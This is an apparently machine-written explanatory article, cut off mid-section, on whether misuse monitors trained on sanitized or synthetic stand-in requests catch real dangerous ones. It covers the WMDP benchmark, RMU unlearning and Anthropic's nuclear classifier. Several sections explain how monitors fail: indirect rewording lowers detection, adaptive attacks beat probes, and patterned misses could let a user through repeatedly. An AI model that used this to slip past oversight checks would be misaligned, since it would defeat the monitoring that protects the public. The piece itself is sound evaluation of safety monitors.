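# Whether misuse monitors trained on sanitized or synthetic requests work on real ones

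## Why misuse monitors are built from stand-ins for dangerous requests

A misuse monitor reads what people ask an AI model, or what the model replies, and flags exchanges that look like attempts to do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, run monitors alongside the models. To build a monitor, a company needs examples of the requests it should catch, but companies usually have few or no examples of the worst ones. Engineers therefore train and test monitors on stand-ins, such as milder questions on the same topic, reworded requests, and prompts that another language model wrote. A set of these stand-ins is called a proxy dataset. A monitor can score well on its proxy dataset and still miss real requests.

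Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, does not rely on this training alone because current methods are not robust enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

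Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during conversations. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, or warn the account holder and, in severe cases, close the account. Human reviewers work alongside the automated systems but cannot read everything, because the classifiers process trillions of tokens (word fragments).

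### Three forms of monitor

A trained text classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are public ones. These classifiers use only the text itself, and oddities in their training examples can affect how they classify it.

A prompted classifier skips that training. The operator instructs a general-purpose language model to judge whether a given text is harmful. This requires no training set, but the operator still needs test examples to find out whether the instruction works. The method is also expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

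A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored model, meaning the numbers the model computes on its way to a reply. To make one, engineers run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit the probe to separate harmful from harmless. In the simplest version the score is

score = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

where x_j is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of weights that the fitting procedure sets. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at six orders of magnitude against medium-sized language-model monitors of comparable performance. A probe can also score every token as it appears, which allows an operator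 to interrupt a reply halfway, as Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, note. Some operators combine the forms, running a probe on everything and a prompted classifier only on the cases where the probe's score is uncertain.

### Why the real requests are missing

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compares one such monitor to an email spam filter. The comparison is fair about what the monitor does but misleading about the data available to build it. Email providers receive real spam in bulk, and their users label it by pressing a button. People who ask about nerve agents don't report their own questions, so monitor developers don't get labels this way.

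Real dangerous requests are hard to collect, most obviously because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even a large random sample of conversations may contain no serious misuse. Many of the real examples a company does have are ones that an earlier filter or reviewer caught. The collection lacks the requests that slipped through, which would be the most useful for improving the monitor.

Privacy protections limit access to many of the remaining real requests. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps neither prompts nor replies from eligible business customers after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. By contrast, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse. No employee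 can read them by default. A small set of approved people can review them, but only through a controlled route such as an automated flag.

Many regulated businesses objected to log retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems analyze them, and flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI is testing a similar design, in which it learns only the category and severity of an alert. Both companies can therefore monitor conversations that their own engineers will never read. This protects customers, but it also deprives the companies of confirmed examples of misuse.

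The law is strictest on child sexual abuse imagery. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on AI and child safety, that AI developers in the United States may not hold the material or train on it, with narrow exceptions. Only law enforcement may generate it, so a developer cannot lawfully prompt a model for it to see whether the safeguards work. Developers report either testing "proxy concepts" or not testing at all. In Britain, too, Hanson (2025), then a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when testing AI for such imagery. Parliament has since loosened the law slightly, and a minister can now permit selected organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing, according to the UK government's *Crime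 and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet.

Some examples are dangerous to collect even where the law allows it. A thief who stole a well-labelled file of real weapons questions would learn which questions matter. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, omits some of the questions written for it for this reason. Examples can also harm the people who review them. Kale and colleagues cite trauma and post-traumatic stress among people exposed to abuse imagery.

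The main obstacles vary by field. Questions about nuclear weapons are rare, and some of the expertise needed to judge them is secret. Questions about hacking are common, and anyone with the skills can write more, but they are hard to label. Alfano and colleagues describe techniques, including network scanning, whose harmfulness depends on whether an attacker or a defender uses them.

### The stand-ins

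The mildest substitute is a sanitized neighbor, a question that keeps the topic or form of a dangerous one but drops the dangerous detail. Kale and colleagues give an extreme case from image generation. They tested whether a model could combine two concepts it had learned only separately, which is how a generator might produce abuse imagery without any in its training data. They trained models on pictures of blond people and, separately, of people in eyeglasses, and the models produced blond people in eyeglasses. The experiment is legal and safe, and it is informative if forbidden concepts combine in the same way as hair and eyeglasses.

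Paraphrases reword a dangerous request without changing what it asks for. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote harmful requests to be more or less explicit and had language models and human annotators confirm that the intent stayed the same. This check matters because careless rewording can make a harmful request harmless while it is still labeled "harmful".

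Synthetic prompts are requests that a language model writes from scratch, usually from a description of what to look for. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, drew up a list of warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and Anthropic first trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts based on that list. Language models can also produce whole conversations through automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and engineers keep the transcripts.

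Finally, researchers compile and share public collections of harmful prompts, such as HarmBench, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. These are free, and they let different teams compare results on the same prompts. Many of the prompts come from people who wanted to test a model and had no use for the answer.

Real projects mix these sources, often unevenly. Kramár and colleagues drew part of their ordinary harmless data from actual user traffic, with personal details removed. Their attack prompts were either curated by experts or generated by a language model. That was a sensible use of what was available, but a classifier can succeed on any dataset with real harmless items and artificial harmful ones partly by telling real text from artificial text. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm is called a shortcut.

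### Three gaps between proxy and reality

The *hazard gap* is the difference in danger between a stand-in and a real request. An undergraduate question about reactor physics shares vocabulary with a weapons question but is not dangerous. If engineers label such questions harmful because they have no more dangerous examples, the monitor may learn to flag the topic, and a test on similar questions will not show whether it responds to the detail that makes a real request dangerous. It is hard to predict whether such a test will overstate or understate the monitor's performance on real requests. A real request may be more blatant than its sanitized counterpart and so easier to flag, or it may be dry and technical, with no alarming words.

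The *style gap* covers differences in how the text looks, such as length, spelling, register, language and number of turns. Style can differ even when the hazard is the same. When Karne made requests less explicit without changing their intent, every monitor in the comparison flagged fewer of them. Length alone can also make a monitor less reliable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones, where a harmful request may be one line among a huge amount of harmless code.

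The *intent gap* concerns the person asking, whose purpose may not show in the words. A legitimate nuclear researcher and a would-be bomb maker can type the same sentence. Someone who wants the answer also adapts after a refusal. OpenAI describes people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts, or disguise a threat as routine research, and says that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. A fixed list of single prompts contains none of this behavior. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, although the techniques handle long prompts much better than earlier probes did.

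Closing one gap between stand-ins and real requests can leave the others just as wide. A faithful paraphrase of a dangerous request has no hazard gap, but it is written by a researcher or a language model who won't make a second attempt. Genuine user conversations have the right style, but a collection that contains only mild misuse provides little evidence about the worst kind. Automated red teaming includes some adaptation, but the attacker writes and persists like a machine.

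### Scores, thresholds and rare events

Most monitors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

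Researchers often summarize the trade-off between catching harmful requests and flagging harmless ones with a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because nobody has to pick a threshold, but it can make a monitor look better than it would be in use because it averages over thresholds that no company would use.

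Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning's Razor* that a classifier which flags a tenth of harmless queries would block legitimate requests from millions of users, and that deployments often need false-alarm rates under 1%. They tested one safety classifier that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. At its default setting, it caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold tightened to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8% of harmful items. Similarly, two of Karne's probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on indirectly worded harmful requests but flagged fewer than half of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

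Harmful requests are rare, which makes matters worse. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is strict by the standards above. The monitor detected 95% of harmful items in the proxy dataset, but on real requests it might detect 95% or 50%.

| | If real detection is 95% | If real detection is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 19 | 10 |
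| Harmful conversations missed | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | about 1,019 | about 1,010 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Missed conversations have increased tenfold, while the total number of flags has fallen by only nine. If false alarms occur independently, their count will vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) from one batch of a million to the next, so the operator can't distinguish a drop of nine from normal variation.

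Reviewing every flagged conversation does not reveal the monitor's detection rate either. Reviewers who confirm ten harmful conversations cannot tell whether the monitor caught ten of twenty or ten of eleven. The number they confirm is the detection rate multiplied by the total number of harmful conversations, and they cannot separate the two from the flags alone.

The direct remedy is to read a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not. *Beyond Simulations (2026)*, a study of a mental-health AI service, had clinicians review 600 randomly drawn conversations to put an upper limit on how many at-risk users the system was missing. By the rule of three, if reviewers read n conversations and find no misses, the true rate of misses is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5%, which is useful when the harm is fairly common. But in the example above,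 where only 20 of the million conversations are harmful, that limit would allow for 5,000 misses. To lower it to ten per million, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no misses, and almost all of those would be private conversations of people who had asked for nothing harmful.

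## WMDP: testing public questions against the ones held back

Experts can also check a proxy dataset by writing dangerous examples, keeping them private, and comparing results on them with results on a sanitized public set. If the results match, the public set is a fair substitute, at least for that purpose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains what seems to be the first published comparison of this kind.

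WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The questions measure what a language model knows, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors. A monitor has to recognize a dangerous request, which it can do without knowing the answer.

### Writing questions close to the hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is ordinary science and computing that a model should keep. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone make or use a weapon. Yellow lies in between, and all the public questions are meant to be yellow. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, describes the aim as removing red knowledge from a model by measuring and removing yellow knowledge, with as little loss of green as possible.

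Subject experts started with a threat model, an outline of the stages an attacker would have to get through, and wrote yellow questions related to the red knowledge at each stage. Some questions cover precursors, which a person would learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge. Others cover neighbors, which are facts from similar work with a different purpose, or components, which are single pieces of little use without the rest. For example, the biosecurity part includes 228 questions on viral vectors, the altered viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells.

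This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, because a model that knows the red facts of a field probably also knows the yellow ones around them. Yellow questions would be weaker training examples for a monitor because they are less hazardous than red ones. A monitor trained to flag questions about viral vectors would mostly flag biologists doing legitimate work.

Domain experts then reviewed the questions and flagged any they considered sensitive, which the team immediately dropped. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations.

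Older accounts of WMDP give different question counts. The first release had 4,157 questions. In April 2024 the team fixed formatting and character-encoding errors and removed some of the cybersecurity questions, according to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software. The paper's latest revision, from November 2026, still lists 3,668 questions.

### Removing knowledge from a model

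The private questions tested a method of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a particular area of knowledge and keeps the rest. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a cleverly worded prompt may still get it out.

Li and colleagues call their method RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It requires two collections of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove, and for biosecurity it consisted of the scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on. The retain set stands for everything else, and here it was Wikipedia articles. RMU then adjusts a few of the model's layers to make this total as small as possible:

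forget loss = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

total = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h_old(t) and h_new(t) are the activations at token t in the original and changed models. The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight given to the retain set. The training replaces the model's internal activations on biosecurity papers with large, meaningless ones that later layers can't use, and keeps its activations on Wikipedia articles as they were.

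The first version of the method, CUT, pushed the model's activations in a direction meant to represent being a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations larger. They switched to a random direction and renamed the method.

RMU did well on the public questions. It cut the biosecurity accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing gives 25%. The model had trained on the papers behind the questions but not on the questions themselves, so the unlearning carried across a kind of style gap, from journal prose to exam questions.

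### The 122 withheld questions

During the review, the experts identified 122 biosecurity questions as sensitive, roughly one for every ten that the team published. Li and colleagues kept these as a private test set and found that Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on the private and public sets, both before and after unlearning. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety had reported the same finding for CUT.

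This is good evidence that the unlearning extended to the withheld questions. The fall of around 30 points is far larger than the margin of error, which with 122 questions is about eight percentage points either way at 95% confidence. It is weaker evidence that the two sets are interchangeable, since the private questions could have been several points easier or harder without anyone being able to tell. Li and colleagues also describe the result as a correlation between public and private scores, but it comes from one model before and after unlearning, and any two scores that both fall will correlate.

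The private questions were also very similar to the public ones. The same project produced both in the same four-option format, so there was no style gap. There was no intent gap either, because nobody was trying to get anything out of the model. The only remaining gap was in hazard, and it was probably small, because the writers had tried to avoid sensitive information and these 122 questions were the ones that reviewers thought had gone too far. Questions written to be as dangerous as possible might have given a different result.

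The shared format may also have made scores on the two sets of questions more alike than the knowledge behind them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public biosecurity questions. The held-back questions came from the same project and could easily share this shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues also removed the public questions that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

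The 46% figure makes RMU's success look a little odd. A model that had only forgotten its virology could still pick the longest answer and beat the 31.2% that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU. This suggests that RMU damaged the model's ability to read text on the subject as well as its memory of the facts, which would fit the way the method works.

The private set may also be less independent than it looks. The forget set contained the papers that the WMDP biosecurity questions were based on. If some of the withheld questions were based on the same papers, the unlearning had trained directly on their sources.

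### Ordinary virology went too

RMU also removed knowledge it was not meant to remove. Li and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three models they applied RMU to, before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
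| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

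Zephyr-7B lost one point on MMLU as a whole, but on introductory virology it lost about half its score and fell to the level of guessing. Similarly, a monitor's false-alarm rate may be very low over all traffic but very high among virologists, who are too few to affect the average.

Accuracy on ordinary virology questions fell to chance, which also weakens the evidence from the private test. If RMU simply ruined the model's knowledge of viruses, accuracy on the withheld questions would have fallen however dangerous they were, and a forget set of harmless virology papers might have worked just as well. RMU was not indiscriminate, since accuracy fell only a few points on college biology and hardly changed on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove. But it seems to have removed knowledge more by topic than by danger.

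Li and colleagues blame the retain set. With only Wikipedia articles as examples of what to keep, RMU had no way to learn to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The altered layers have to respond differently to the text they scramble and the text they spare, so training them is somewhat like fitting a classifier. Here the two classes were technical biology and encyclopedia articles, with no hard negatives, which are harmless items chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

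Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers, the obvious addition to the retain set, but left them out because they found that RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different. Similar text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. The team published the unused papers, hoping that later methods could make better use of them.

### Filters built from WMDP

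Unlearning of this kind is also easy to reverse. Li and colleagues took another model they had treated with RMU and trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. They regard RMU as a safeguard for closed models, whose developers control any further training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the developer can't run a monitor on other people's computers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative for open-weight models, which is to filter the training data to keep the capability from developing.

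A data filter is closer to a misuse monitor than anything in the WMDP paper, because it decides whether a text is hazardous, although the text is a training document and not a user's request. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs largely from WMDP material. The first stage checked each training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biosecurity forget set. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed the filter. The rest went to a small text classifier trained on 198,184 documents: biology papers that experts had labelled as proxies for dangerous knowledge, general biology papers, and general text. The general biology papers served as hard negatives, which RMU had lacked.

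The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered this way. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the key terms had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models scored at chance on a version of the public WMDP questions that does not show the options side by side, but kept their scores on general tests. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. The models could still use hazardous information if the prompt contained it.

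These are strong results, but nearly everything in the experiment traces back to one proxy collection of papers, the forget set. It provided the key terms for the filter, the text for the retraining attack, and the abstracts from which a language model wrote 1,000 extra test questions. The main test was the public WMDP questions, whose writers had used the same papers. A filter derived from these papers should be good at removing what the questions ask about. That would not establish whether it also removes red knowledge that the papers do not cover, and O'Brien and colleagues are careful to say "proxy knowledge" throughout.

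O'Brien and colleagues' general-knowledge scores also leave out the subject RMU damaged most. They dropped virology and medical genomics from both of their MMLU measures because the topics overlap too much with WMDP. That is reasonable for measuring unrelated knowledge, but it means the stable scores are no evidence that a filtered model can still answer a medical student's questions about viruses.

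One of O'Brien and colleagues' failed experiments used synthetic data. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into training, hoping that false beliefs would displace true ones. This did not improve on filtering alone, and in many cases the models' scores on the proxy questions went up. The errors should not have taught the models correct biology, and the researchers suspect that the fake papers instead made them familiar enough with biological language to guess better at multiple-choice questions. If so, they were using a shortcut, and anyone who took the scores at face value would have wrongly concluded that the models knew more about dangerous biology.

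Unlearning research still relies on the public questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measures forgetting by accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts, and *ICCU* (2026), another unlearning paper, describes the 3,668 public questions as its measure of hazardous knowledge. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a data filter on sanitized biology and then tested it on withheld hazardous material. The direct evidence that WMDP scores track more dangerous knowledge still comes from the 2024 comparison on Zephyr-7B. Newer models contain far more knowledge, and a model that answers nearly every public question correctly could still do well or badly on the private ones.

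## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US government

The WMDP team could write dangerous biology questions, withhold them and run its own comparison. An AI company can hardly do that for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which questions are dangerous work for governments and much of what they know is secret. In the United States, many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic had the conversations a monitor would have to read, but it had promised its users privacy. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, using synthetic test prompts that both sides could see.

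### From secret tests to a shareable list

The work began in April 2024 with red teaming. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse them for purposes such as developing weapons. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Testers could presumably draw on everything they knew, since only people with clearance would read the transcripts, but this secrecy also kept outsiders from learning anything about the results.

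After a year of this, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. The company has not said whether this is a trained classifier, a prompted one or a probe. In its own account, Anthropic mentions synthetic prompts only for testing, but Axios reported that the company also used them for training.

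Anthropic built the test by generating hundreds of prompts from examples NNSA provided. Some were concerning and some benign, and each had an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

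NNSA's check is valuable because someone without a weapons background may not be able to tell a dangerous question from one that only sounds dangerous. When a proxy dataset has wrong labels, a classifier is rewarded for repeating the dataset makers' mistakes. Experts of this kind have reviewed few of the stand-ins that companies use for dangerous requests.

But the check could cover only what NNSA was free to share. If some of the best signs of a serious weapons question are secret, they are missing from both the list and the prompts, and reviewing those prompts won't add them. NNSA could in principle run the classifier on prompts it keeps secret and publish only the scores, much as Li and colleagues did with their withheld biology questions. Neither partner seems to have reported such a test.

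### What the August 2025 figures can bear

In the published test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic called the testing preliminary. It did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. With no false alarms, every wrong label is a missed harmful prompt, so:

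share of labels that are wrong = share of prompts that are harmful × share of harmful prompts missed

0.038 = s × 0.052

s ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, or between 71% and 75% allowing for rounding. Anthropic has not released the actual counts, so those below are estimates calculated from the published percentages, assuming a test of exactly 300 prompts.

| | Harmful prompts (about 219) | Benign prompts (about 81) |
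|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 208 | 0 |
| Not flagged | about 11 | about 81 |

The accuracy figure, which Anthropic rounded to 96% and put near the top of its announcement, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test. On a service where 20 conversations in a million are harmful, a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.998%.

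The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of all 81 prompts passing would still be roughly 5% (0.963 to the power of 81), and the classifier would wrongly flag about 370 of every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

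The true false-alarm rate may well be far lower, but Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts, with no false alarms among them, to show in this way that it was below 0.1%. Nearly three quarters of Anthropic's prompts were harmful, although measuring the false-alarm rate requires the larger sample. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 benign prompts that a language model presumably wrote are weak evidence for that.

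Even the 3.7% limit assumes that the benign prompts were new to the classifier. Anthropic and NNSA tested and revised the classifier more than once, and Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from fresh prompts. If the team adjusted the classifier or chose its threshold using the same prompts it later reported on, the results on benign prompts and the detection rate would both look better than they would on new prompts.

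The classifier detected 94.8% of around 219 harmful prompts, with a tolerable margin of error of about three percentage points either way. It would be more useful to know what the eleven or so missed prompts had in common, if anything, but Anthropic has not described them. If the misses were random, someone who got past the classifier once would probably be caught on the next attempt, but if they shared a subject or a way of asking, someone who discovered it could get through repeatedly. Anthropic did say that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples, which makes the misses a little more worrying, since subtler requests should be harder to catch.

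News coverage overstated what the test showed. Axios first misreported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, and later corrected the story. Axios also described the classifier as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The test used only labeled texts and involved no scientists or spies, so it did not measure the intent gap.

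### What happened on real traffic

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on some Claude conversations as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company reported that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic data, but that the classifier still performed well.

The classifier unexpectedly flagged some conversations with Claude about nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East put them in the news, although nobody was attempting misuse. This is a clear case of distribution shift. A team that writes benign prompts about reactors, radiotherapy and arms control can easily leave out questions about later news events. The failure is still a little awkward, because NNSA had designed its indicators not to flag discussions of nuclear policy, and conversations about a nuclear crisis in the news are similar.

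Anthropic corrected these errors by adding a second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The conversations looked suspicious individually, but reviewing them together made it clear that they were about the same news. Anthropic concludes that synthetic data rarely captures the gray areas of real conversation and that several tools together are more precise than one. Both conclusions seem right, and the company deserves credit for publishing the failure in the same post as the synthetic test result of zero false positives.

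The second step works only on conversations the classifier has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch conversations the classifier missed. It also comes too late to help a user whose conversation an operator has interrupted in real time. This delay hardly matters while the classifier only sends conversations for review, but it would matter if Anthropic let the classifier block replies.

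The best evidence that the classifier can catch anything outside its own test comes from Anthropic's red teamers. It flagged the prompts of some who were doing routine adversarial testing of the company's systems and did not know it was running. This result is less circular than the 94.8% figure because these red teamers can't have tuned their wording to suit the classifier, as the makers of a synthetic test set might do unintentionally, and they had no reason to follow NNSA's indicators.

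The red-team evidence is also much less precise, because Anthropic has not said how many prompts the red teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any. The prompts were deliberately concerning, so they may have been easier to catch than questions from someone who wants the answer and has good reason to make the request look innocuous. Anthropic counts these catches as true positives, which is fair for a test of whether the system was working, but it has not published a detection rate on real misuse or reported that the classifier found any. There may have been none in the traffic it monitored.

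The secrecy and privacy rules that led the partners to use synthetic prompts also make real traffic hard to judge. Anthropic says it decided that the Middle East conversations flagged by the classifier were benign, and its account mentions no review by NNSA. Reviewers can easily recognize current events without a security clearance. A technical conversation might be harder to classify because they would lack some of the necessary knowledge, and experts who have it might not be allowed to read the conversation.

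Anthropic argues that a private company can't assess nuclear risks well on its own, and that a classifier can do harm by blocking engineering students or by letting someone get help building a weapon. Synthetic prompts let Anthropic and the government work together without sharing the information each had to protect, and the resulting classifier was put into use. This is a good argument for building it. Even if its real detection rate were 60%, the classifier would be better than nothing, provided nobody relied on it as though the rate were 94.8%.

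### After the announcement

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the arrangement. It said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it co-founded for leading AI developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. NNSA is well placed to help them because it leads the US government's testing of leading AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page.

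No other company seems to have publicly announced using the classifier or one built the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page links to the Axios story but reports no adoption. It also says the Forum will release material on nuclear threats only after expert review, so a company could have adopted the method without announcing it.

Outside experts have said little about this classifier in particular, but some have questioned how much any such tool can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026), which summarizes workshops with nuclear security specialists, mentions classifiers only in passing, as one possible safeguard among several. It says the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), from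 the same workshop series, adds that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device from public information.

If they are right, each missed weapons question matters less than it might seem. But the classifier may also be designed to detect the wrong risks. The workshops concentrated on theft of material and sabotage of nuclear plants, and their participants worried mostly about models combining large amounts of public information about particular sites. NNSA's indicators, as Anthropic describes them, concern weapons development. Questions about a power station's layout might not match any of them, and the Forum points out in its paper that knowledge that is harmful on its own is hard to identify in this field. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time would struggle to detect this kind of misuse, whatever data it was trained on.

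Case Lackner and Kara also doubt that AI safeguards can block every route to misuse, because nuclear facilities differ widely and keep so much secret. They conclude that the people who protect the facilities will bear most of the burden.

Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department when it announced a wider multi-year agreement with the department. Then, in early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of Anthropic technology. Neither side seems to have said publicly what the review meant for the classifier.

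The order would not by itself switch off the classifier, which runs on Anthropic's side, but it would put the classifier's upkeep at risk. Only NNSA can use classified knowledge to revise the indicators or check new test prompts, and without that help a company's list of indicators would slowly go out of date. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting its own analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. They could judge flagged conversations, including the real ones that Anthropic had kept out of NNSA's tests, but secrecy rules would presumably still limit what any of them with a weapons background could write into a classifier.

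## Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic's nuclear classifier began with a written list of warning signs, and a company can write a similar policy for any misuse it can describe. A written policy can replace collected attacks in two ways. Engineers can have a language model write thousands of training examples from the policy, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers. Or they can give the policy to a language model every time it judges a text, which is how OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works.

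### From rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the policy a constitution. It lists categories of forbidden and allowed content in plain language. Their constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

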